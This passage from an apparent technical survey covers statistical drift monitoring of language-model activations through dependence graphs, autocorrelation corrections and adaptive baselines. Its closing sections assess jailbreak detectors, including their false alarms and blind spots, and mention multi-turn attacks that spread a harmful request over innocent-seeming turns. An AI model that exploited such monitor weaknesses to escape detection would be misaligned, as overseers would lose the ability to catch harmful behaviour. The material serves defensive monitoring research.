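$$\ell_{\text{ref}}(K_{\text{ref}}) + \ell_{\text{test}}(K_{\text{test}}) - \lambda_1\big(\lVert K_{\text{ref}} \rVert_1 + \lVert K_{\text{test}} \rVert_1\big) - \lambda_2 \lVert K_{\text{ref}} - K_{\text{test}} \rVert_1$$

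The $\lambda_1$ term favours few edges in each graph. The $\lambda_2$ term makes many entries exactly equal across the two matrices, so small random differences no longer count as changes.

Liu, Quinn and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation*, go further and estimate only the difference, which halves the number of parameters. They model the ratio of the two densities. Let $p$ be the density of the reference data and $q$ that of the test data, as before. If both have pairwise interactions, the ratio is

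$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{N(\delta)} \exp\Big(\sum_{i \le j} \delta_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the change in the interaction between units $i$ and $j$. For Gaussian units with mean zero, it is minus the change in their precision entry, and for an Ising model it is the change in their coupling. Interactions that are the same in both windows cancel.

The constant $N(\delta)$ makes $q$ integrate to 1. In an ordinary graphical model, the corresponding constant is often impossible to compute, but here it is just the average of the exponential over the reference distribution, so the reference window provides an estimate. The method chooses $\delta$ to maximise

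$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}} \sum_{x \in \text{test}} \sum_{i \le j} \delta_{ij}\, x_i x_j \;-\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{n_{\text{ref}}} \sum_{x \in \text{ref}} \exp\Big(\sum_{i \le j} \delta_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big)\Big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \le j} |\delta_{ij}|$$

The ratio acts as a weight on each reference input, so that the weighted reference window resembles the test window. A pair gets a nonzero $\delta_{ij}$ only if its average product still differs by at least $\lambda$ between the weighted reference window and the test window after the weights account for the other changes.

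Both graphs can be dense, because the penalty applies only to the difference between them. Suppose the language of the prompt gives every pair of units a weak edge. If these edges are the same in both windows, all 8.4 million cancel. But if the traffic becomes more multilingual, every pair changes a little, and the assumption of a sparse change fails. This kind of drift seems at least as likely in practice as a change in a few isolated pairs.

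Liu, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Support Consistency of Direct Sparse-Change Learning in Markov Networks*, worked out how much data the method needs to find exactly the right changes. With $m$ units and $d$ changed interactions, the test window must grow in proportion to

$$d^2 \log \frac{m^2 + m}{2}$$

and the reference window in proportion to the square of the test window. If the density ratio is bounded, the first rate is enough for both windows. For 4,096 units and 10 changes, the formula gives about 1,600, and its square is about 2.5 million. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these are not actual sample sizes, but they show how much harder the unbounded case may be. The number of neighbours doesn't appear in the formula, so hubs do no harm.

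For Gaussian units, the ratio is unbounded whenever the test data has a larger variance than the reference data in some direction, as in the three-unit example. If the variance in some direction more than doubles, the weights have infinite variance, and a few extreme reference inputs can dominate the average. A drift monitor can usually collect far more reference data than test data, which helps.

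Liu and colleagues (2013) simulated 40 Gaussian variables and weakened 15 of the edges. The density-ratio method and jointly fitted regressions with a penalty on their difference did about equally well with 100 observations per window, but the density-ratio method did better with 50. Separate graphical lassos did poorly in both cases.

The ranking of the methods is more believable than the best ones' reported performance. As described, the simulation changed each affected partial correlation from −0.10 to −0.05. With 100 observations per window, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of at least 0.14 from chance alone, so no method should be able to separate changed from unchanged edges clearly. Perhaps the simulated changes were larger than described.

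A second simulation used nine variables that were dependent but uncorrelated. When one variable is far from zero, its neighbours tend to be close to zero. Transforming each variable separately cannot make such data Gaussian. With 5,000 observations per window, the density-ratio method was clearly the best, provided that it used a richer set of polynomial terms instead of the products $x_i x_j$. A monitor of activations could use the same terms for relations like the one between aircraft speed and wingspan, but it would need more parameters per pair.

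Liu and colleagues also looked for changes in how often 10 keywords appeared together on Twitter before and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. To remove chance findings, they shuffled the observations between the two periods 100 times, reran the method each time, and dropped any edge that it detected in more than five of the shuffled runs. A drift monitor needs this kind of shuffle because it removes only the difference between the windows and keeps the dependence between units, which shuffling each unit's values separately would destroy. A hundred shuffles are enough for the 45 pairs of keywords, but far too few to control false alarms over millions of pairs.

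### Which units changed?

An operator who receives an alarm will want to know which units to inspect. The score by Idé and colleagues compares how each unit depends on the others in the two windows. It takes three steps:

1. Standardise the units and fit a graphical lasso to each window.
2. For unit $i$, take its fitted distribution given all the other units, $p_A(x_i \mid \text{rest})$ in one window and $p_B(x_i \mid \text{rest})$ in the other. Compute the KL divergence between them, averaged over the values that the other units take in window A.
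3. Repeat with A and B swapped, and use the larger of the two results as the unit's score.

For the change in the chain, the exact matrices give scores of 0.14 for units 1 and 3 and 0.04 for unit 2, so the highest scores correctly identify the pair whose correlation rose. If instead only the link between units 1 and 2 strengthens from 0.8 to 0.9, those units score 0.15 and 0.14, and unit 3 scores exactly zero.

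Idé and colleagues tested the score on sensor data from prototype cars, not on activations. They had 79 normal runs and 20 faulty ones, each with 44 sensor variables and about 150 time points. In the faulty runs, two sensors were miswired. Both still worked properly on their own, so only their relations with other sensors were abnormal. When Idé and colleagues compared normal with faulty runs, the score ranked the miswired sensors above the rest with an AUROC of 0.96. A cruder score, which used the fitted graph only to list each sensor's neighbours, reached 0.93. A version that replaced the graph with each sensor's two strongest correlations reached 0.87.

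These are each method's best results over several settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. They also measure only how well the score finds the faulty sensors in a run already known to be faulty. The experiment did not compare normal runs with each other, so it does not measure the false alarm rate.

### Broken dependencies in network traffic

*XION* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, August 2026) uses a dependence graph both to detect a problem and to locate it, again on data other than activations. It looks for attacks in records of computer network traffic. Each record describes one connection with 79 features, such as packet lengths and the time between packets.

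XION first transforms each feature to be roughly Gaussian, then fits a graphical lasso to harmless traffic. For every feature with neighbours in the graph, it fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks the coefficients) to predict the feature from those neighbours. A new record's violation score for feature $i$ is

$$v_i = \frac{|x_i - \hat{x}_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the prediction and $\sigma_i$ is the usual size of the error on harmless traffic. The system raises an alert if at least two features have scores above a threshold, which was 2.5 for one dataset and 3 for the other. XION therefore tests single records against a fixed graph, whereas a drift monitor compares windows.

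The comparison method was Isolation Forest, which scores a record by how few random splits it takes to separate that record from the rest of the data. Recall is the share of attack records that a method flagged.

| Dataset and attack | Recall, XION | Recall, Isolation Forest | AUROC, XION | AUROC, Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, HTTP flood | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Slowloris | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
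| CIC-IDS-2018, SSH password guessing | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15, denial of service | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15, exploits | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15, reconnaissance | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, Isolation Forest was better than XION on all three attacks in the first dataset, and XION was much better on all three in the second. AUROC is a fairer measure than recall here, because comparing recall favours XION, which raised more false alarms (22% against Isolation Forest's 14% on the first dataset, and 17% against 10% on the second). Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani claim that XION matches or exceeds Isolation Forest's recall in every scenario, but that is not quite true of SSH password guessing.

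Gaussian thresholds on activations can produce far more false alarms than expected. In the second dataset, 70 features had neighbours. If their errors were Gaussian and independent, only about 1.6% of harmless records would have two or more scores above 3. The actual rate was about ten times higher, so the errors probably had heavy tails or tended to occur together.

XION's main attraction is that its alerts come with a list of broken relations. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, who developed XION, judged how well these lists fitted published descriptions of six attacks. They rated the fit as good for three attacks and partial for the other three. For Shapley-value explanations of Isolation Forest's alerts, they rated it as good for one attack, partial for four and absent for one. They didn't compare XION with a Mahalanobis distance on the same features, which would have shown whether the sparse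 graph improves detection. They also leave for future work the question of how changes in harmless traffic affect XION.

### Testing a stream as it arrives

A sequential detector checks for a change again and again as data arrive, and tries to raise an alarm soon after one occurs. Keshavarz, Michailidis and Atchadé (2018), in *Sequential change-point detection in high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models*, use prediction errors much like XION's, but average them over a short window. Given the reference precision matrix $K$ and the next $w$ observations, they compute for each unit

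$$Y_i = \frac{1}{w K_{ii}} \sum_{t=1}^{w} \Big(\sum_j K_{ij}\, x_{tj}\Big)^2$$

This is the average squared error in predicting unit $i$ from the other units, divided by the normal value of that error. It comes from the likelihood of each unit given the rest, and should be close to 1 if nothing has changed.

The function $f(y) = y - 1 - \log y$ is zero at 1 and positive elsewhere, so it registers units that become easier to predict as well as units that become harder. The detector adds up $f(Y_i)$ over all units, subtracts the expected total under no change, and divides by the standard deviation:

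$$T = \frac{\sum_i \big(f(Y_i) - g_1(w)\big)}{g_2(w)\, \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}^4}}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the partial correlation of units $i$ and $j$, with $R_{ii} = 1$. For large $w$, $g_1(w)$ is about $1/w$ and $g_2(w)$ is about $\sqrt{2}/w$. The sum over $R_{ij}^4$ accounts for related errors in linked units.

Keshavarz and colleagues prove that $T$ is approximately standard normal in large sparse graphs when nothing has changed. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per test. An operator testing 100 separate windows a day would get about one false alarm daily, so a practical threshold would have to be higher. The proof also requires that the largest number of neighbours any unit has, multiplied by the average number, grows more slowly than the square root of the number of units. For 4,096 units that square root is 64, so even one hub with 100 neighbours would cast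 doubt on the normal approximation.

The detector has a built-in delay because it needs $w$ observations to make a decision. Keshavarz and colleagues suggest a delay proportional to the logarithm of the number of units. For 4,096 units, that logarithm is about 8. Such a short delay is possible when many units change, because their small deviations add up.

The detector estimates its reference graph from an initial stretch of data and updates it in batches as long as there is no alarm. For 4,096 units with up to four neighbours each, the theory requires about 12 million observations before the first change, multiplied by an unknown constant. Updating is also risky for drift monitoring, since slow drift can enter the reference graph before it triggers an alarm.

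In simulations with a known starting graph, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 1%. With 800 units and a delay of 15 observations, the detector missed about 1% of changes that affected the whole network. But those changes multiplied the entire precision matrix by a constant, which rescales all the variances and leaves every partial correlation unchanged, so simple tests of single units could have detected them too. In another experiment, also with a delay of 15 observations, the detector detected about 99% of changes that raised half of the matrix's eigenvalues by 20%. This is better evidence that it can detect changes in dependence, because such changes generally alter partial correlations.

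Small changes are much harder to detect. Keshavarz and colleagues show that the detector cannot reliably find a change confined to one unit and its edges in a large network, because noise from the other units obscures it. Suppose the chain in the three-unit example is part of a network of 4,096 units, and the other 4,093 are independent and don't change. When the correlation of units 1 and 3 rises to 0.8, the expected value of $T$ reaches 2.33 only after about 4,300 observations.

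The detector would also point to the wrong unit. The reference graph predicts unit 1 from unit 2 alone, and the correlation of those two units hasn't changed, so the average error for unit 1 stays the same. The error for unit 3 also stays the same. Only unit 2 becomes harder to predict, and its expected $Y$ rises to 1.35. XION's violation scores would have the same problem, because they also use fixed regressions. Idé's score avoids it by fitting new regressions to the test window.

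Fixed regressions miss some changes completely. If two units are independent in the reference data and have no edges to any other unit, the best prediction for each is its mean. If they later become correlated but their variances stay the same, their prediction errors keep the same average size, and the expected $Y$ of both units remains 1. Keshavarz and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic can't detect changes that leave every unit's average error the same, but believe such cases are uncommon in practice. However, a new edge between two unconnected units is the simplest change a dependence graph can undergo. Rotating the activations onto the principal components of the reference window could make the problem much worse, because the detector would then respond only to changes in the components' variances.

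## How does nonstationarity cause false alarms?

The tests for a changed graph assume that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution until the change. Language model activations satisfy neither assumption. Successive tokens have related activations, so a window contains less information than the same number of independent tokens would. Normal activations also vary with the token's position, the topic of the text and the time, so a monitor can find a real difference between two windows of ordinary traffic.

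A sequence is stationary if its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on time or position. Neighbouring tokens in a stationary sequence can still be strongly dependent, so correcting for that dependence doesn't correct for a distribution that changes, or vice versa.

### What 10,000 tokens are worth

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a unit's activation and its own activation a fixed number of tokens (the lag) earlier. If two unrelated units both change slowly, they will often move in the same direction for a while by chance, so their estimated correlation varies more than it would for independent observations. The usual Fisher test doesn't account for this extra variation, so it produces too many false positives, as *Assessing time series correlation significance* (2024) points out.

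The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated sample. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review formulas for it that go back to 1935. For two unrelated units recorded on $N$ tokens,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} a_k b_k}$$

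where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two units' autocorrelations at lag $k$. If each unit's autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor with every token, so that $a_k = a^{|k|}$ and $b_k = b^{|k|}$, the sum is a geometric series and the formula becomes

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\, \frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

When both units have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones (10,000 × 0.19 / 1.81). The true standard error is then about 3.1 times the one computed by assuming independence. A threshold of 1.96 computed standard errors is therefore only 0.64 true standard errors, and chance alone exceeds it about 53% of the time.

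| Lag-one autocorrelation of both units | Value of 10,000 tokens | False alarms in a nominal 5% test | False changes among 8.4 million pairs, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 13% | about 55 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 | 53% | about 500,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84% | about 4.7 million |

The last column is the expected number of false changes when an operator compares two windows of 4,096 unrelated units. The Bonferroni correction should make even one false change unlikely, but it fails badly because it relies on the same wrong standard error.

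Autocorrelation also increases the amount of data needed to detect a real change. In the chain of three units, detecting the changed link with 90% probability took about 450 independent observations per window. If all three units have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 and their autocorrelations decay at the same rate, each window needs about 4,300 successive tokens.

Brain imaging has the same problem. Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's brain. The two people's resting activity was unrelated, so a 5% test should have flagged about six regions. It flagged 40 before correction for autocorrelation and three after.

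The formula multiplies the two units' autocorrelations, so a pair's effective sample size shrinks only if both units are autocorrelated. If one unit has an autocorrelation of 0.9 and the other has none, the effective sample size is still the full 10,000 tokens. The correction therefore has to differ from pair to pair, and Afyouni and colleagues found that it varied substantially in brain data.

The formula also assumes that the two units are unrelated, but a drift monitor mostly compares correlations that aren't zero. Afyouni and colleagues propose a more general estimator that also includes the correlations between the two units at different lags. Calculating these for 8.4 million pairs takes a lot of computation, and the estimator still assumes stationarity.

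Estimating the correction from data adds noise. The estimator in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (2024) can give a negative variance for a correlation, and the usual fix is to use the variance for independent observations instead. A monitor that did this automatically for millions of pairs would leave some of them uncorrected.

### How long activations stay similar

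Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured autocorrelation in five language models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they computed

$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T\right]$$

where $\phi_T$ is the layer's activation vector at the last token of a text, after centring and rescaling, and $\phi_{T-\tau}$ is the vector $\tau$ tokens earlier. This is roughly an average of the individual units' autocorrelations that gives more weight to units with a large variance. Single units can be far above or below it, so it can't replace the values $a_k$ and $b_k$ in the formula.

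Deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at every lag. In the shallowest layers it faded within a few tokens, while in the deepest it reached a plateau that lasted for the whole text.

Cagnetta and Acevedo connect this to the persistence of SAE latents, which they define as the average number of consecutive tokens on which a latent fires. Among the 1,000 most active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the mean persistence rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so more frequent firing alone doesn't explain the increase.

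Persistence and total autocorrelation had a correlation of 0.86 across the 26 layers of this model. The correlation was weaker in some other models, such as Gemma 2 9B, where it was about 0.6. Both quantities tend to rise with depth, so a correlation across layers is modest evidence that one causes the other. An intervention gives better evidence. While a long-lasting latent was firing, removing it from the activations lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% for a latent that was active but did not persist.

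Runs of 1.8 tokens are too short to do much harm by themselves. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 5% of tokens, in runs that average 1.8 tokens, and each latent's next state depends only on its current one. Each latent's on/off state then has a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.41, and 10,000 tokens give about as much information about the correlation between the two latents as 7,000 independent tokens would.

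The plateau is more worrying, because even a small component shared by all tokens of a text can make estimated correlations much noisier. Cagnetta and Acevedo traced the plateau to such a component, since it disappeared when they subtracted each text's mean activation. Suppose a window contains 20 texts of 500 tokens each, and 20% of each unit's variance comes from differences between texts. Each unit's autocorrelation between any two tokens of the same text is then 0.2, however far apart they are. For two unrelated units, the variance of the estimated correlation grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.2², or about 21, so the 10,000 tokens estimate the correlation only as precisely as about 480 independent tokens would.

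An operator who put the measured lag-one autocorrelation of 0.2 into the short formula would get about 9,200 instead. The number of separate texts in a window can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

### Later tokens have different activations

In a language model that reads from left to right, each token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the thousandth token's activations can draw on much more text than the first's. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured how this affects activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the Pile, a large public text collection.

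They first estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position. For many texts, they took the activation vector at position $t$, scaled it to length 1, and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\text{tr}(C_t^2)}, \qquad C_t = \mathbb{E}[x_t x_t^\top]$$

If the vectors spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $k$. In both models, $d_{\text{eff}}$ rose steadily with position. Randomly reordering the positions within each text produced a stationary surrogate, in which $d_{\text{eff}}$ stayed nearly constant.

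Part of the rise may come from a change in the mean activation rather than the covariance, because the formula doesn't subtract the mean. For example, if half of the squared length lies along one direction common to all texts and the rest is spread evenly over 100 others, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4. If the common direction's share drops to 30%, $d_{\text{eff}}$ rises to about 10.5, even though the rest is still spread evenly over the other 100. Whether the mean or the covariance changes, the distribution of activations depends on position.

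The autocorrelation also depended on position. Lubana and colleagues compared each token with tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier and found that the similarity clearly differed at different points in the text, so no single effective sample size is right for a whole text.

They also projected each activation vector onto the space spanned by the vectors before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance. This is far more than the roughly 12% of a random vector's variance that 500 random directions would capture in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and it fits the strong dependence between tokens that Cagnetta and Acevedo found. However, it doesn't show that earlier vectors could predict 80% of the variance, because the projection uses the current vector to choose the best combination of earlier ones.

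A change in text length is enough to cause an alarm in a monitor that pools all tokens. If users start pasting long documents into their prompts, the test window will contain more late tokens than the reference window, even if the subject matter is the same. Recording only the last token of each prompt makes the observations much less dependent but doesn't remove the effect of position, since the last token of a longer prompt comes later.

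SAE latents also have this problem. Lubana and colleagues argue that standard SAEs are built on the assumption that tokens are independent and that about the same number of latents are active throughout a text. They prove that if the number of latents an SAE may use is no larger than the local dimension of the activations, an accurate SAE has to switch between different sets of latents even for nearly identical activations. As the dimension grows along a text, this switching could become more common, and it would change which latents fire together.

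### A new mix of topics

A change in the mix of topics can change the correlations between units even if nothing changes within any topic. Suppose users write about two topics. Units 1 and 2 both have a mean activation of +1 on the first topic and −1 on the second. Within each topic, their activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is about the first topic, the difference between the topics adds $4\pi(1-\pi)$ to each unit's variance and to their covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore

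$$r = \frac{4\pi(1-\pi)}{1 + 4\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The correlation is 1/2 = 0.50 with equal shares and 0.36/1.36 = 0.26 with a 90/10 mix. With 1,000 independent inputs in each window, the difference is about 6.2 standard errors by the Gaussian formula, above even the Bonferroni threshold of 5.8 for 4,096 units. If hundreds of units respond to the topic in the same way, all of their pairwise correlations change together.

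Detecting a change of topic is statistically correct, because the pooled distribution did change, but it is a false alarm for an operator whose model handles both topics well. A more precise test would raise such alarms more often.

### Matching the reference to the test window

The most direct remedy is to sort the reference tokens by position and topic, then compare each group in the test window with the same group in the reference. In the two-topic example, the correlation within each group is zero both before and after the topic mix changes.

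Splitting the data by topic makes each comparison noisier. In a 90/10 mix, only 100 of 1,000 test inputs are about the rarer topic, so the standard error of a correlation within that topic is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for all 1,000. The operator can instead reweight the reference data to match the new mix. To go from 50/50 to 90/10, inputs about the more common topic get a weight of 1.8 and those about the rarer topic get 0.2. The expected reference correlation is then 0.26, as in the test window, but the uneven weights make 1,000 reference inputs equivalent to about 610 equally weighted ones.

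The logging system records position exactly, but the operator has to estimate the topic with a classifier or by clustering. If a single group contains several topics, changes in their proportions still cause alarms. Matching also hides every change in the mix, including harmful ones, such as spam rising from a tenth of the mail to half, so the operator should use a separate monitor to track how common each topic is.

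### Resampling whole conversations

Matching doesn't make neighbouring tokens independent. An operator can shuffle data between the windows, as Liu and colleagues did with the Twitter keywords, and compare the observed difference with those the shuffles produce. This avoids correcting a formula for every pair of units, but the shuffle has to move whole conversations at a time. Shuffling single tokens would remove the autocorrelation within conversations and make chance differences look smaller than they are.

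The method needs enough conversations, however long they are. With 10 in each window, there are only 184,756 ways to divide the 20 conversations between the two windows, so no p-value can be smaller than about 1 in 185,000. The Bonferroni correction for 8.4 million pairs requires a p-value of about 1 in 170 million. A better approach, which needs only a few hundred shuffles, is to record the largest change over all pairs in each shuffle and raise an alarm if the largest change in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of these values.

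Shuffling is valid only if the conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information when nothing has changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier responses and sources of retrieved text change. If one user has many conversations, the operator can shuffle users instead. If traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, the operator may have to shuffle whole weeks, but the monitor then needs months of data.

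### Removing a moving mean

A changing mean creates correlation in the same way as a mix of topics. If the means of two unrelated units both rise steadily from −1 to 1 during a window, and each unit varies around its mean with variance 1, their correlation over the whole window is 0.25. Subtracting each unit's overall mean doesn't remove this correlation, because the trend remains.

Rey, Curbelo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graphical Lasso*, estimate the moving mean and the graph together. They assume that the observation at time $r$ is $x_r = f_r(\phi) + v_r$, where $f_r$ gives the mean at that time, $\phi$ is a short list of unknown parameters, and $v_r$ is Gaussian noise with one fixed precision matrix. The method alternates between three steps:

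1. Given the current graph, draw many candidate values of $\phi$ and keep the one that fits the data best.
2. Subtract the resulting mean from each observation and run the graphical lasso on what remains.
3. Accept the new estimates only if they improve the overall fit, and use the weighted candidates to decide where to search next.

The method reportedly recovers the graph better than the ordinary graphical lasso. The simulations had 10 units and a mean that depended on four parameters through trends, waves and exponentials. The analyst has to supply a function that computes the mean for every unit and time from the parameters. That may be possible for a daily cycle in traffic, but no simple function of time describes how 4,096 units respond when a conversation turns from cooking to tax law. The method also assumes that the graph never changes, so a drift monitor would have to fit each window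 separately.

Subtracting each text's own mean is simpler, and Cagnetta and Acevedo showed that it removes the plateau in real activations. It would also work in the two-topic example if each text had one topic and many tokens, because it would remove the difference between the topics, whatever their mix.

Subtracting a text's mean activation can also remove the signal that a monitor needs. EleutherAI's covariance-based detectors worked mainly when normal and anomalous prompts had different mean activations. If a model behaves anomalously throughout a text, subtracting the text's mean removes that difference. It also doesn't correct for changes in the covariance across positions in the text.

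### Graphs that change over time

A time-varying graphical lasso accepts that the normal graph moves. It divides the data into successive periods and estimates a precision matrix $K_t$ for each, with a penalty on changes from one period to the next. With $\ell_t$ for the Gaussian log-likelihood of period $t$, it maximises

$$\sum_t \big(\ell_t(K_t) - \lambda \lVert K_t \rVert_1\big) - \beta \sum_{t \geq 2} \lVert K_t - K_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

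This extends the joint graphical lasso from two windows to many. With a larger $\beta$, each period's estimate uses more data from neighbouring periods, but small or brief changes are smoothed away.

Rey and colleagues note that methods for time-varying graphs generally assume a mean of zero. If the mean changes within a period, that change affects the estimated edges. In the two-topic example, such a method would estimate a link between units 1 and 2 that weakens as the mix changes, although the units aren't linked within either topic. The estimate correctly describes the pooled data, but it can't distinguish a harmless change in the mix from a change in how the units interact.

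The method seems more useful for learning how much each edge normally changes. An operator could fit it to several weeks of trusted data, then raise an alarm only for larger changes. With 4,096 units and 24 hourly graphs, this would require estimating about 200 million possible edges, so it would be practical only for far fewer units.

### Baselines that follow the data

An adaptive baseline replaces old reference data with recent data, so that gradual harmless changes stop causing alarms. Xie cites work on multi-agent AI systems, where fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn or face changing inputs. However, an adaptive baseline can also miss a harmful change if the change is gradual.

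Suppose the correlation between units 1 and 3 in the chain rises by 0.01 a week, from 0.64 to 0.80 over 16 weeks, and each week provides 10,000 independent observations. The weekly change is between 1.2 and 1.9 standard errors and the Bonferroni threshold is 5.8, so a monitor that compares each week with the one before will almost certainly never raise an alarm. A monitor that compares each week with the original reference will probably raise one in the fifth week, and by the sixteenth the difference is about 24 standard errors.

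A longer memory helps an adaptive baseline detect slow drift, since comparing current data with a baseline from four weeks ago would show about four times the weekly change. Some drift will still be too slow to detect this way, so it makes sense to keep a fixed reference as well. The adaptive baseline can detect sudden changes with fewer false alarms, and the fixed one shows how far the system has moved in total. Someone should check the model's accuracy on recent data before updating the fixed reference, because the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing harmful has happened.

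### A decline that starts before the reference period

Even a fixed reference can be bad from the start. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) monitored the outputs of language models, not their activations, over 100-turn dialogues. Each turn contained a report of events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each completed 30 dialogues with the full conversation history.

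Given the full history, all three models answered roughly 60% of the questions correctly over turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. When they saw a correct summary of the current state instead, their accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71%. Accuracy with the full history also collapsed in dialogues whose questions never became harder, to 10% to 14% over the same turns, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary.

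Şenol had planned to use the dialogues of constant difficulty as examples of normal behaviour for setting alarm thresholds. But accuracy collapsed in those dialogues too, so in most configurations no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms below 5%. The main monitor was also too slow. It averaged over 20 turns and discarded its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, long after most of the accuracy was lost.

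Signals that can be computed without correct answers did not solve the problem. In GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated responses rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. This similarity compares the text of the responses, so a monitor based on it would have shown the model becoming slightly more stable. Agreement between the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and only after most of the accuracy was gone.

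Pooling dialogues makes changes easier to detect. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 0.8, the smallest drop that a 20-turn average from one dialogue can reliably detect is 0.24. Pooling six dialogues lowers the smallest detectable drop to 0.10, and pooling 18 lowers it to about 0.05. These figures assume independent turns and a single test, so the real values are higher.

Pooling does not fix a bad reference, and matching by position could make it worse. If an operator built a reference for turn 50 from the dialogues with full history, an accuracy of 0.1 and the activations that went with it would count as normal. The reference for each position has to come from conversations in which someone has checked that the model still answered correctly.

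## Does an alarm mean that the model is failing?

An alarm from a dependence monitor shows that recent activations differ from the reference, but the model may be making no more mistakes than before. Suppose 90% of the questions a language model receives are about cooking and 10% are about tax, and it gets 5% of the cooking questions and 30% of the tax questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If tax questions rise to half of the traffic, the error rate rises to 17.5%. If gardening questions instead replace the cooking questions, and the model gets 5% of those wrong too, the error rate stays at 7.5%. Both changes would probably set off an alarm.

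More generally, the error rate is

$$R = \sum_x q(x)\, e(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of input $x$ in the traffic and $e(x)$ is the probability that the model gets it wrong. Activations can only reveal changes in $q$. Such a change is harmful if it favours inputs with a high $e$, and harmless or even helpful otherwise. The error rate can also rise because $e$ rises while $q$ stays the same. That happens in a pure concept shift, which changes no activation at all. So an alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for worse performance.

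### Alarms on harmless inputs

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. JailDAM, a jailbreak detector, is trained only on benign prompts and flags whatever looks different. It uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate network for images and text, but otherwise works much like an unsupervised monitor of activations. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes two tests of JailDAM, one in which the benign test prompts resembled the training prompts and one that added unfamiliar benign data, such as VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images.

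| Benign test prompts | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

(Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are jailbreaks.)

For every 100 jailbreaks it caught, the detector raised about 5 false alarms in the first test and about 76 in the second. Precision can fall just because a test contains a larger share of benign prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so its drop means that the detector scored many of the unfamiliar prompts like attacks.

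If every harmless prompt in a test resembles the training data, a detector of novelty will look like an excellent detector of attacks. On such a test, a plain Mahalanobis distance computed from the activations of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, had an AUROC of 0.994.

The study's remedy is to use examples of attacks as well. It compresses the activations to 256 numbers and scores each prompt by

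$$s(x) = \min_{\text{benign}} d(x) - \min_{\text{malicious}} d(x)$$

where each term is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest dataset of that kind. A medical image may be far from the benign data, but it is probably also far from the attacks, so its score need not be high. On a harder benchmark with a type of attack left out of training, this score reached an AUROC of 0.986 with LLaVA's best layer, compared with 0.789 for JailDAM. It still flagged about 15% of benign prompts at the chosen threshold. The remedy also depends on having examples of the harm, which an operator watching for unforeseen problems doesn't have.

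### Failures on familiar-looking activations

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several turns that each seem innocent. The contrastive detectors missed these attacks until the training data included 5 to 10 examples.

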